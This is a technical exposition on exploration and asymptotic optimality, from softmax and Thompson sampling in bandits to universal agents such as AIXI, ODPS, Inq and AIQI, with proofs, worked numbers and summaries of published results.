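| 0.5 | never tries B | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The agent tries B only if γ is above about 0.602. For γ close to 1, the chance of abandoning a good B is between about 12 and 18 times 1 − γ. This chance is positive for every fixed γ, and an agent that abandons a good B falls 0.1 short in every later round. Planning therefore delays the failure and makes it less likely, but the agent is still not asymptotically optimal.

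### Letting the discount factor tend to 1

The last two columns of the table tend to zero as γ tends to 1. This is an instance of a general theorem about families of agents with one agent for each discount factor.

The normalized regret Reg(π, μ, γ) is the average shortfall of policy π in environment μ, and it lies between 0 and 1. A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies π_γ has normalized regret that tends to zero in every environment of the class as γ → 1. If a countable class is learnable and the prior has full support, meaning w(μ) > 0 for every environment μ in the class, then the Bayes-optimal policies for this prior, one for each γ, also have normalized regret that tends to zero in every environment of the class.

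To prove this, let π_γ be a family that learns the class. Its average regret under the prior, Σ w(μ)·Reg(π_γ, μ, γ), tends to zero. Each term does so, and because the terms are at most w(μ), which has a finite sum, dominated convergence lets us exchange the limit and the sum. The Bayes-optimal policy b_γ minimizes this average, so its own average is no larger. No term in the sum is negative, and so

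Reg(b_γ, μ, γ) ≤ (1/w(μ))·Σ w(ν)·Reg(π_γ, ν, γ),

which tends to zero for every μ.

Every class of bandits with the same finite set of arms is learnable. For example, an agent can try the arms in turn on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and pull the arm with the highest average payout on all other rounds. The trials take up a vanishing fraction of the time, but each arm gets infinitely many of them, so the averages converge to the true means. (Classes in which one early mistake does permanent damage need not be learnable.)

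The theorem is consistent with Rothschild's result because the two take different limits. Rothschild fixes γ and follows one agent through time, which may stop learning. The theorem compares agents with different γ, and more patient agents explore longer before stopping. For a fixed γ, the rounds after an agent stops exploring carry little discounted weight, so its normalized regret can be small even if its mistake is permanent.

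### Softmax over average rewards

The Gibbs agent can't compute the average score of every arm on every outcome, but it can use the average payout from the rounds in which it pulled the arm. In round t, it pulls arm i with probability proportional to

w(i)·exp(β_t·μ̂_i),

where μ̂_i is that average so far. This rule goes by the names softmax and Boltzmann exploration, and it is common in reinforcement learning.

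The agent soon corrects an average that is too high because it pulls that arm often, but an average that is too low can persist because the agent rarely pulls the arm. Under full information, any schedule that grew without bound but more slowly than n was safe, whereas here even a logarithmic schedule can grow too fast.

If there are finitely many arms and the schedule is β_t = c·ln t with 0 < c ≤ 1, then almost surely the agent pulls every arm infinitely often and V_t → U*. The proof has three steps.

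Step 1. All averages lie between 0 and 1 (an arm with no pulls yet can start at any value in that range), so β_t·μ̂_i lies between 0 and c·ln t. The probability of pulling arm i in round t is therefore at least w(i)·t^(−c), which is at least w(i)/t. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite.

Step 2 shows that, with probability one, the agent pulls every arm infinitely often. The pulls aren't independent, so the earlier form of the second Borel–Cantelli lemma doesn't apply, but an extended version allows probabilities that depend on the past. By this version, with probability one, the agent pulls an arm infinitely often exactly when the arm's pull probabilities, each computed from the history so far, sum to infinity. By step 1, these sums are infinite for every arm.

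Step 3. The successive payouts of each arm are i.i.d., regardless of the rounds in which they occur, so by the strong law of large numbers each arm's average payout tends to its true mean. If arm i has a mean Δ_i > 0 below the best arm's, the probability of choosing it, divided by the probability of choosing the best arm, is eventually at most a constant times exp(−β_t·Δ_i/2), which tends to zero. Hence V_t → U*.

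The limit c = 1 is sharp. Suppose a rival arm always pays r, and the better arm pays 1 with some probability p between r and 1, and 0 otherwise. If the better arm's first payout is 0, its average stays at 0 until the agent pulls it again. With equal prior weights, the probability of doing so in round t is

1/(1 + exp(β_t·r)) ≤ t^(−cr).

If cr > 1, these probabilities have a finite sum, so with positive probability the agent never pulls the better arm again. For any c > 1, choosing r between 1/c and 1 produces this failure.

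When the other arm always gives a reward of 0.5, the failure requires c > 2. Suppose c = 4, the better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts by pulling each arm once. If the better arm's first reward is 0, the agent pulls it again in round t with probability 1/(1 + t²), starting from round 3. The probability that it never does is the infinite product of t²/(1 + t²) over t ≥ 3, which is about 0.68. Since the first reward is 0 with probability 0.4, the agent never returns to the better arm after a first reward of 0 in about 27% of all cases.

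The safe schedule avoids this but converges very slowly. At c = 1, if two arms differ by Δ, the agent is about t^(−Δ) times as likely to pull the worse arm as the better one at round t. For Δ = 0.1, the worse arm still gets about 20% of the pulls at t = 1,000,000 and 6% at t = 10^12. Over the first million rounds the agent loses about 22,000 units, even if we ignore errors in the averages. Its total regret grows roughly like T^0.9, which is sublinear, as convergence requires, but close to linear.

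The gradient bandit algorithm, another softmax rule, doesn't need a cautious schedule. It keeps a number for each arm, draws an arm by softmax from these numbers, and adjusts them after every payout. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the algorithm converges to the best arm almost surely at any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same mean. As an arm's probability approaches 1, the adjustments in its favour shrink, so the combined probability of the other arms falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t. By the same Borel–Cantelli argument, the agent can't keep pulling a single arm for ever. A further argument is needed to show that the probability of the best arm approaches 1.

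### The theorem of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) state in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* that softmax exploration is suboptimal under any monotone schedule, which appears to conflict with the convergence proof for β_t = ln t. Their abstract combines two results.

Theorem 1 states that there is a two-armed bandit with payouts between 0 and 1 on which every fast schedule, meaning one with β_t > 2·ln t for all t ≥ 1, has linear regret. The example is the one above, with a rival that always pays 0.5. The proof assumes β_t ≥ c·ln t for some c > 2, so it doesn't cover schedules only slightly above 2·ln t. Using a rival that always pays 0.9 extends the proof to these schedules, because the probability of pulling an unlucky better arm at step t is then at most t^(−1.8).

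By Proposition 1, a schedule that grows more slowly than ln(tΔ²)/Δ makes the regret grow faster than (ln T)/Δ, even if the agent knows both means exactly. With the schedule c·ln t, for example, the shortfall in round t is about Δ·t^(−cΔ), so the total grows like T^(1−cΔ) unless c is at least 1/Δ. For Δ = 0.1, logarithmic regret therefore requires c ≥ 10, far above the level at which an unlucky first pull can lead the agent to abandon the better arm.

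"Suboptimal" thus refers to the rate of regret. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed that regret of order ln T is the best possible. Regret of T^0.9 is suboptimal by that standard, but it is still compatible with V_t → U*. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues make the same distinction for an earlier schedule by Singh and co-authors, which adapts to the data so that each arm is chosen with probability at least 1/t. Its regret is sublinear, but for any small α > 0 there are examples on which the regret is at least of order T^(1−α).

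| Schedule, from the first round | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| c·ln t with c ≤ 1 | converges to U* almost surely | sublinear, but can be close to linear |
| c·ln t with 1 < c ≤ 2 | can fail against a rival that pays more than 1/c | linear in those cases |
| c·ln t with c > 2 | can fail against a rival that pays 0.5 | linear in those cases |

A schedule may grow faster if it starts late. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues keep β_t = 1 for the first 16e·K·(ln T)/Δ² rounds, where K is the number of arms, and then switch to ln(tΔ²)/Δ. The regret is then of order K·(ln T)/Δ². With two arms, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the initial phase lasts about 120,000 rounds and adds about 5,700 to the regret. If the averages are accurate by then, the remaining rounds add only about 20 more. However, the designer has to know both Δ and T in advance, and the method amounts to exploring first and then committing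 to one arm.

An agent can draw exactly from a softmax distribution by adding independent Gumbel noise to each β_t·μ̂_i and choosing the arm with the largest sum. The ordinary rule thus gives every arm the same amount of noise, however often the agent has pulled it. Their preferred remedy, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, instead adds noise of size C/√N_i to the average of an arm with N_i pulls. An arm with one unlucky pull then keeps its large noise while its rival's noise shrinks, so the agent is certain to try it again. The regret is of order (ln T)²/Δ for each inferior arm, and the agent doesn't need to know Δ or T.

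*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) makes a simpler change by adding some pure exploration to the softmax rule. The amount can be arbitrarily small, but the paper's regret bounds don't cover the case where it is zero.

Another approach corrects the scores with importance weighting. In each round, an arm's estimate is its observed payout divided by the agent's probability of pulling it, or zero if the agent pulled another arm. The expected value of this estimate is the arm's true mean. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite a regret bound of order K·(ln T)²/Δ for an algorithm of this kind by Seldin and Slivkins.

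### Many good arms

Neglecting the best arm does little harm if many others are nearly as good. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves a regret bound for softmax in this situation. It introduces the bound by claiming that, with few arms, any monotone schedule can lead to linear regret. That claim goes beyond Theorem 1, and the schedule ln t is a counterexample to it.

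In their model there are m arms, each of which pays 1 or 0. Nature draws the arms' means independently from a prior with a linear upper tail: for small ε, the probability that a mean lies within ε of 1 is between two constant multiples of ε. The uniform distribution has this property. The agent pulls every arm once and then uses softmax over average payouts with

β_t = (c/δ)·ln t, where c > 1 and δ is of order (ln T)/m.

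This schedule is far too fast for two arms. With the constants from their simulations, T = 50,000 and m = 224, it is about 41·ln t. Nevertheless, the regret averaged over the prior is at most of order m + T/m, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is smallest when m is about √T, where the regret is of order √T. An agent that always pulls the arm with the highest average achieves the same rate.

The proof looks for arms that never have a bad spell. If an arm's mean is at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least e^(−1/2)/3 ≈ 0.20 its average stays above 1 − 2δ after every one of its pulls. About a fixed fraction of δm arms will be of this kind. Call their number r. In any round, an arm whose average is below 1 − 3δ then has a pull probability of at most

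(1/r)·exp(−β_t·δ) = t^(−c)/r,

which has a finite sum over t. Apart from these rare draws, a clearly inferior arm gets only its initial pull and the pulls during lucky spells when its average is too high. Together these cost about m up to logarithms. The arms the agent normally uses are within a few multiples of δ of the maximum, which costs about T·δ, or T/m up to a logarithm.

The bound doesn't give asymptotic optimality for a fixed set of arms, because the term T/m grows linearly in T when m is constant. The regret per round tends to zero only if m also grows, but more slowly than T. The average over the prior can also be small even when the losses on particular sets of arms are large.

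Overman and Bayati ran simulations with the arms' means drawn from a uniform distribution. They compared a greedy agent, which always pulls the arm with the highest observed average, with annealed softmax, using the schedule above, and Thompson sampling, which draws a mean for each arm from its posterior and pulls the arm with the largest draw. With 20 arms and 50,000 rounds, the average regret was 1,056 for greedy, 604 for softmax and 102 for Thompson sampling. Tracking uncertainty, as Thompson sampling does, helped greatly when there were few arms, but softmax did better when there were many. With 400 arms and 5,000 rounds, softmax had a regret of 398 and Thompson sampling 444.

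Thinning the upper tail of the prior, which makes good arms rarer, increased the greedy agent's regret and so confirmed the importance of good arms. From the thickest tail to the thinnest, regret rose about ninefold with 50 arms (from 43 to 389), but only about 2.3-fold with 400 arms (from 266 to 613).

With 2,000 arms, pulling each arm once at the start adds about 1,000 units of regret, roughly half of the total for greedy and softmax over 50,000 rounds. Overman and Bayati therefore also tested agents that score arms by their posterior means, which exist before any pull. In the same setting, when each arm's prior mean was close to its true mean, this version of softmax had a regret of only 77, compared with 908 for Thompson sampling. With noisy prior means, the figures were 174 and 1,166. But with only 20 arms, the noisy prior did more harm, and softmax had a regret of 588, compared with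 123 for Thompson sampling.

A common prior can bring back incomplete learning. If every untried arm has a score of 1/2, the first arm to succeed has its score raised to 2/3, and the greedy agent then stays with it for a long time, even if it is mediocre. A prior mean of 0.9 that counts as a single observation prevents this. If an arm fails on its first pull, its score drops to 0.45, below the 0.9 of the untried arms, so the agent tries one of those.

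Overman and Bayati are motivated by the training of language models on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) sample several answers to a question and raise the probability of the better ones, without tracking what the model is uncertain about. If the model already gives correct answers a reasonable probability before this training, those answers may play the role of the many good arms. They call this a structural analogy, not a formal result about GRPO, because their bandit has no questions, no shared structure between arms and no sequence of decisions. In the journal version, they add that real systems share parameters between answers and learn from dependent samples. They also say that the mechanism weakens if near-optimal arms are rare.

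### How Thompson sampling escapes incomplete learning

In each round of Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one model from its posterior and pulls the arm that is best under that model. This method needs no temperature schedule. In the example with arms A and B, this agent pulls B in the first round with probability 0.45, while the myopic agent pulls it with probability zero.

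Suppose the agent pulled B only finitely often. After the last pull, the posterior probability that B is good would stay at some fixed q > 0, and the agent would pull B with probability q in every later round. These probabilities sum to infinity, so by the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent would almost surely pull B again, which is a contradiction. The agent therefore pulls B infinitely often and learns whether B is good, so its probability of pulling the better arm tends to 1.

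The same idea works for any countable class of bandit models with finitely many arms, if the true model P has positive prior weight. Let b(Q) be the arm that the agent pulls when it draws model Q.

Step 1. The posterior weight w_t(Q) of each model Q is its conditional probability given the history so far, under the mixture of all models. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, each weight converges to w_∞(Q), the conditional probability of Q given the whole infinite history. The limits add up to 1. Both statements hold with probability one under the mixture, and therefore also under P, because the mixture gives P positive weight.

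Step 2 is to show that the limit w_∞(P) is almost surely positive under P. The mixture probability that P is the true model and w_∞(P) = 0 equals the expectation of w_∞(P) restricted to the histories where w_∞(P) = 0, so it is zero.

Step 3. Let Q be any model with w_∞(Q) > 0. Its draw probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent draws Q, and therefore pulls b(Q), infinitely often. If Q and P disagreed on the payout distribution of an arm pulled infinitely often, the likelihood ratio of Q to P would tend to zero, as in the i.i.d. case, and so would the weight of Q. Q must therefore agree with P on b(Q). By step 2, the agent also pulls b(P) infinitely often, so Q agrees with P on that arm too.

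Step 4. Under Q, arm b(Q) is at least as good as b(P), and Q gives the correct values for both. Since b(P) has value U*, so does b(Q). Therefore, b(Q) is optimal for every model Q whose weight stays positive in the limit. The limiting weights sum to 1, so the total weight on all other models tends to 0, and V_t → U* almost surely.

The posterior need not converge to P. If the best arm always gives a reward of 0.9 and no other arm is better under any remaining model, the agent may never learn exactly how bad the others are. The myopic agent also keeps positive weight on P, but it may never take the action that is best under P, as step 3 requires.

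Thompson sampling explores less as it learns. If B is bad, its posterior odds of being good fall by a factor of about e^0.081 with each pull, so the expected wait until the next pull grows. Ignoring random fluctuations, the agent pulls B about 140 times in the first million rounds and loses about 14 units. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite a result by Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal that a Gaussian version of Thompson sampling has regret of order ln(TΔ²)/Δ for each inferior arm, and at most of order √(K·T·ln K) whatever the gaps. These regret rates and the convergence proof assume that every arm stays available on the same terms whatever the agent did before, which is not guaranteed when actions can change the environment.

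## Universal agents in repeated episodes and in one unending history

A chess player's moves change the position, so they are not independent trials like the pulls of a slot machine. Whole games can still be independent if every game starts from the same position and the opponent doesn't learn. A fixed policy's scores over successive games, or episodes, are then i.i.d. Each policy is like an arm of a bandit, but a universal agent has infinitely many arms, one for each program, and some programs never halt.

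### Independent episodes

In 2011 Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, presented an algorithm that copes with both problems. The algorithm, ODPS for short, goes through a numbered list of all programs in epochs. In epoch n it does three things:

1. It tests each of the first N_n programs for E_n episodes. A program gets C_n computing steps for each action, and if it hasn't halted by then, ODPS acts on whatever the program has written so far.
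2. It selects the program with the highest average score.
3. It runs the selected program for X_n episodes.

All four numbers tend to infinity, and they must satisfy

N_n/E_n → 0 and N_n·E_n/X_n → 0.

The first condition limits the effect of luck on the selection, and the second makes the fraction of episodes spent on testing approach zero. The environment within an episode can have hidden states and random transitions, but it must have finitely many states, and the length of an episode must have a bounded mean and variance. Let σ² be a bound on the variance of a program's score, and let U* be the supremum of the values of all programs under all time limits.

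The value of the selected program then converges to U* in probability. To prove it, fix ε > 0. The average of E_n scores has variance at most σ²/E_n, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses the program's value by ε/4 or more with probability at most 16σ²/(ε²·E_n). By the union bound, the probability that any of the N_n averages misses by that much is at most

(N_n/E_n)·(16σ²/ε²),

which tends to 0. If none of them does, the selected program's value is within ε/2 of the best value among the programs tested.

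That best value tends to U*. The only difficulty is a program that does well when ODPS cuts it off after c steps but badly when it has more time. Another program on the list simulates the first for c steps and then halts, so extra time doesn't change what it does.

By the second condition, the average score over all episodes up to the end of epoch n also converges to U* in probability. The value of the running program doesn't converge, because every epoch includes tests of bad programs.

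For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality allows a much weaker first condition. The probability that any average misses by ε/4 is then at most

2·N_n·exp(−E_n·ε²/8),

which tends to 0 for every ε if (ln N_n)/E_n → 0. The number of programs can therefore grow far faster than the number of episodes for each, for example like exp(√E_n). Suppose we want all averages to be within 0.025 of the true values with probability 95%. For 1,000 programs, Chebyshev's inequality requires 8 million episodes per program and Hoeffding's about 8,500. For a million programs, the numbers are 8 billion and 14,000. If E_n also grows faster than ln n, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, and by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the value of the selected program converges almost surely.

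The relaxed condition can't be weakened further in general. Suppose one program always earns 0.6 and all the others bet on a fair coin. Each program plays its own episodes, so the bettors' scores are independent even though they all follow the same policy. A bettor averages more than 0.6 with probability about exp(−0.02·E_n), apart from a factor that shrinks more slowly. If N_n grows like exp(0.03·E_n), some bettor almost certainly outscores the safe program, so ODPS selects a policy whose value is 0.5. If the safe program's value is closer to 0.5, even slower exponential growth has the same effect.

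Glasmachers and Schmidhuber tested ODPS on a task with 49 states, a six-by-eight grid plus an exit. The agent observes a single bit in each state. Its two actions move it left or right, but they swap roles in some rows, and each has the opposite effect 30% of the time. Every step brings a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the agent should leave as quickly as possible. To keep the search practical, they used tables as programs, with each table assigning an action to each combination of recent observations.

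The optimal policy uses the last three observations and first appears as program 128. With N_n = 10n programs in epoch n, it was available from epoch 13, but ODPS identified it reliably only from about epoch 20. Each program was tested for E_n = n·log(n + 1) episodes, rounded up. If the logarithm is natural, that is 35 episodes in epoch 13 and 61 in epoch 20. In the early epochs, the best test score was far above what the selected program then earned, because it was the highest of many noisy scores. N_n/E_n tends to zero under this schedule but is still above 2 at epoch 100, so the Chebyshev bound does little to explain the success after 20 epochs.

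ODPS relies on the resets between episodes. Losing a queen in one game doesn't affect the next game, so ODPS can test every program on the list, including the worst.

### One unending history

Without resets, the agent has a single history h, a growing sequence of actions, observations and rewards between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action. The reward at time t is weighted by a discount γ_t, and these weights have a finite sum. V(π, ν, h) is the expected discounted future reward of policy π in ν after h, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*(ν, h) is its supremum over all policies. If μ is the true environment, the shortfall of π after h is V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h).

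AIXI is the Bayes agent for this setting. Its prior gives each computable environment ν a weight of about 2^−K(ν), and ξ is the resulting mixture. After every history, it takes the action that maximizes expected discounted reward under ξ, assuming it will keep choosing actions this way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's actions even in the limit, but that a limit-computable agent can come within any ε of the optimal value under ξ. ODPS is an ordinary program, and it requires the policy to be computable but not the environment.

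Part of the i.i.d. theory still applies to AIXI. The prior gives μ positive weight, so AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions merge with the true probabilities, and its total prediction error has a bound like Solomonoff's. But these results don't cover actions that AIXI never takes. The same gap causes incomplete learning in bandits.

### When the Bayes agent succeeds

The earlier theorem about discount factors tending to 1 compared different agents. Hutter proved a version for a single agent over time in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if its shortfall tends to 0 with probability one in each of them, even when it takes over from another agent. If such a policy exists for a countable class, then the Bayes agent that gives each environment in the class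 positive weight is also self-optimizing.

To see why, let the self-optimizing policy take over after t rounds of the Bayes agent's history, and let Δ_t(ν) be its shortfall in ν. The argument for the earlier theorem, with posterior weights in place of prior weights, then bounds the shortfall of the Bayes agent b:

V*(μ, h_t) − V(b, μ, h_t) ≤ (1/w_t(μ))·Σ w_t(ν)·Δ_t(ν).

The posterior weight w_t(μ) almost surely stays bounded away from zero, by the same martingale argument as for i.i.d. models. Each term of the sum tends to zero because, if Δ_t(ν) doesn't, the history belongs to a set that has probability zero under ν, and w_t(ν) then tends to zero almost surely. Since the posterior weights converge to limits that add up to 1, the whole sum also tends to zero.

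The condition requires that, whatever the Bayes agent has done so far, some policy can still do well. Hutter shows that the condition holds for ergodic Markov decision processes with a suitable discount. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one.

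The self-optimizing policy in his proof acts at random for k steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best plan for those estimates. Over a lifetime of m steps, the random phase loses a share k/m of the rewards, and the estimates add an error of order 1/√k. These are equal when k = m^(2/3), giving an average shortfall of order m^(−1/3). For a million steps, that means 10,000 random steps and a shortfall of 0.01 times a constant. For a finite class, the Bayes agent that plans for m steps achieves at least this rate.

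The constant can be enormous. For example, with ten states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of 1/2, Hutter's lower bound on the probability of reaching a given state in nine random steps is about four in a million.

For a single agent with no fixed lifetime, the theorem requires the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that carry most of the discount weight, to grow without limit. It does so with the weights γ_t = 1/t², because about half of the weight remaining at time t lies beyond time 2t. An experiment of any fixed length therefore eventually takes up a negligible share of the remaining weight. Bandits are a simple case of ergodic Markov decision processes, so with these weights the value of the Bayes agent that chose between arms A and B tends to 0.6 almost surely if B is good. Under a geometric discount, γ_t = γ^t, the horizon stays constant, so the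 theorem doesn't apply.

### Lasting consequences

The class of all computable environments has no self-optimizing policy, for two reasons. One is that some mistakes are permanent. In one environment, going left on the first move leads to heaven (reward 1 forever) and going right leads to hell (reward 0 forever). In another, the two are reversed. A policy that goes left with probability q has an expected loss of 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second, so its expected loss is at least 1/2 in one of them, however little future rewards are discounted. An i.i.d. environment can't contain such a choice, because a bad action there reduces the reward in only one round.

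Lattimore and Hutter point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that asymptotic optimality ignores this loss. An agent in hell gets the same reward whatever it does, so its shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal. They see no way for learning algorithms to avoid this problem in environments with traps.

Even if the true environment has no traps, the agent can fail because it believes in them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show this with a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π, such as "always pull arm A", and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it reward 0 forever. For a small ε > 0, the new mixture

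ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ

is still universal, since every computable environment keeps positive weight. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). A deviation has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects a value greater than ε from doing so.

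For ε = 0.1, programs from the original machine need at most 4 extra bits on the new one. In the i.i.d. setting with full information, even a 1,000-bit penalty only delayed the forecaster, but here the agent never collects the data that would correct its prior. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI can get stuck in this way on any bandit arm with nonzero expected reward. This can happen even though the bandit has no trap, because AIXI's class contains environments that do. A class of i.i.d. bandits contains no traps, because each pull affects only the current payout.

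In another example, AIXI predicts a binary sequence and earns 1 for each correct bit. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, the later penalty that the prior predicts for leaving this policy has no effect, and AIXI predicts well.

These results also weaken two other defences of AIXI. The first is Hutter's proof that the Bayes agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must choose differently after some history. Some computable environment produces that history and then gives the first policy maximum reward forever and the second none.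 The second defence is that AIXI maximises average value over all computable environments, weighted by its prior. But with a suitable change of universal machine, a policy that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible average.

### Exploration that must run long

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's shortfall would vanish at least on average in all computable environments. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) refuted this for any fixed prior. In Lattimore and Hutter's summary of the proof, AIXI eventually stops exploring. This can happen without a dogmatic prior, and AIXI then fails in an environment that may later reward actions it has given up.

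Lattimore and Hutter also proved that, if the discount is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Suppose a policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in an environment μ that pays 1/2 for "up" and 0 for "down". Call the number of steps that carry the next quarter of the discount weight a quarter-horizon, which is 29 steps for a geometric discount with γ = 0.99. From some time T onwards, the policy never plays "down" for a whole quarter-horizon, because each such stretch would reduce its value by at least 1/8.

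Now let ν be the same as μ, except that after time T, playing "down" for a whole quarter-horizon unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The policy never does this, so it gets the same rewards in ν as in μ, and its value in ν is at most 1/2. An agent that switched permanently to "down" would have a value of at least 3/4. The policy's value is therefore at least 1/4 below optimal at every time after T.

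An agent can learn about a bandit arm from scattered pulls, but in ν it learns nothing from 28 downs followed by an up, however often it repeats them. Past failures don't rule out ν either, because T can be arbitrarily late, whereas the arms of an i.i.d. bandit never change.

No computable deterministic policy is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, even on average. For any such policy, some computable environment runs the policy's program to predict its action, then gives reward 0 for that action and 1 for any other, so the shortfall is always 1. An i.i.d. environment can't react to the agent in this way.

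A longer horizon helped the Bayes agent in ergodic Markov decision processes, but here it makes optimality harder to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter consider the weights γ_k = 1/(k(k + 1)), which are close to 1/k². To find every possible reward, an agent with these weights would have to explore from time t to time 2t, for infinitely many t. If exploring means giving up reward, the agent gives it up for a fixed fraction of its life so far each time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that with these weights no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

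### Agents that explore at random

The proof that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal relies on a definite time T after which long exploration has ended. If the agent explores at random, T is random too, and no single environment can be built around it. The agents in the table explore at random, so the proof does not apply to them.

| Agent | Environments | Discount | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
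| Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which explores in random bursts | all deterministic computable | geometric | running average of the shortfall tends to 0 almost surely |
| Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn environment | any countable class that contains the true one | any with a finite sum | shortfall tends to 0 in mean and in probability |
| Inq, which explores when it expects to learn | all computable, including stochastic | bounded horizon | shortfall tends to 0 almost surely |
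| AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards and sometimes acts at random | those that satisfy a grain-of-truth condition | geometric or faster | shortfall is at most ε in the limit, almost surely |

Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that fits the history. At each step k it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts log k steps. With natural logarithms, that makes about 14 bursts and 95 random steps in the first million. The bursts grow longer than any fixed horizon, and there are infinitely many of them, so the agent almost surely tries any sequence of actions that would expose a harmful error in its current model. The agent isn't computable, because no program can find the first environment that fits the history.

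In general environments, Thompson sampling draws an environment from the posterior and follows that environment's optimal policy for a whole effective horizon before drawing again. In a bandit, it can redraw after every pull. But suppose a reward requires ten specific actions in a row, and the environment containing it has posterior weight 0.1. An agent that redraws at every step would complete the sequence with probability about 10^−10, while one that keeps its draw for all ten steps would succeed with probability 0.1.

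*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that the expected shortfall tends to zero. As in the bandit proof, the environments that keep some posterior weight must in the long run agree closely about what the agent will see, and the agent follows the optimal policy of each with a probability that stays above some positive number. If two of them disagreed about the results of one of these policies, they would therefore also disagree noticeably about the agent's own future. So the true environment μ and the drawn environment ρ nearly agree about the value of each other's optimal policy. Writing π_μ and π_ρ for these policies and leaving out the history,

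V(π_ρ, μ) ≈ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≥ V(π_μ, ρ) ≈ V(π_μ, μ) = V*(μ).

The theorem even covers the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), for which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. But convergence in mean allows infinitely many lapses, and here a lapse can last a whole horizon. The same paper proves that regret grows more slowly than time under further conditions on the discount and the environment. The main one is recoverability, which roughly requires that past mistakes don't permanently reduce the value the agent can still reach, so it rules out environments with traps.

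For some years, nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) answered yes in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*, which introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq). The more Inq expects to learn from exploring about which environment it is in, the more likely it is to explore. If its horizon is bounded, its value approaches the optimal value with probability one.

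### Agents that predict their own returns

All these agents for unending histories use models of the environment. Kim and Lee developed Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), which they describe as the first model-free agent proven to be asymptotically ε-optimal in general environments. For each action, AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture over return-predictors to predict its own return, which is the discounted sum of its next H rewards, rounded down to one of M levels. It picks a random action with a fixed probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted mean return.

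The return for an action isn't known until H steps later, so AIQI can't update its predictions at every step in the usual way. Instead, it uses N separate mixtures in rotation, where N is at least H. Each mixture makes a prediction every N steps, by which time the return it last predicted is known.

The proof first compares the agent with a version of itself that improves only its next action. Let Q(h, a) be the agent's value if it takes action a now and then continues as usual, and Q*(h, a) its value if it acts optimally after a. Write D(h) for the shortfall and g(h) for the one-step gap, the difference between the largest Q(h, a) and the agent's actual value. Every Q*(h, a) is the sum of Q*(h, a) − Q(h, a) and Q(h, a), so

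D(h) ≤ max_a [Q*(h, a) − Q(h, a)] + g(h) = γ·E[D(h′)] + g(h),

where h′ is the history after one step with the maximizing action. Applying this L times gives

D(h) ≤ γ^L + Σ γ^l·E[g(h_l)],

where l runs from 0 to L − 1 and h_l is the history after l such steps. If the agent can't gain much from improving any single action along the way, it can't be far from the optimum overall.

The histories h_l contain actions that AIQI might take only by chance. AIQI takes each of the |A| actions with probability at least τ/|A|, so any sequence of l actions has probability at least (τ/|A|)^l. Predictions that merge with the truth on AIQI's own history must therefore also become accurate on these sequences. The final bound has five parts, each at most ε/5. They come from the rewards beyond L steps, the rounding of returns, the cutoff at H steps, the random actions, and the vanishing prediction error.

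For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem's conditions hold if the agent takes a random action once in 10,000 steps and uses 10,000 levels of return, a return over 917 steps and 1,307 mixtures. Since τ is fixed, the shortfall need not tend to zero.

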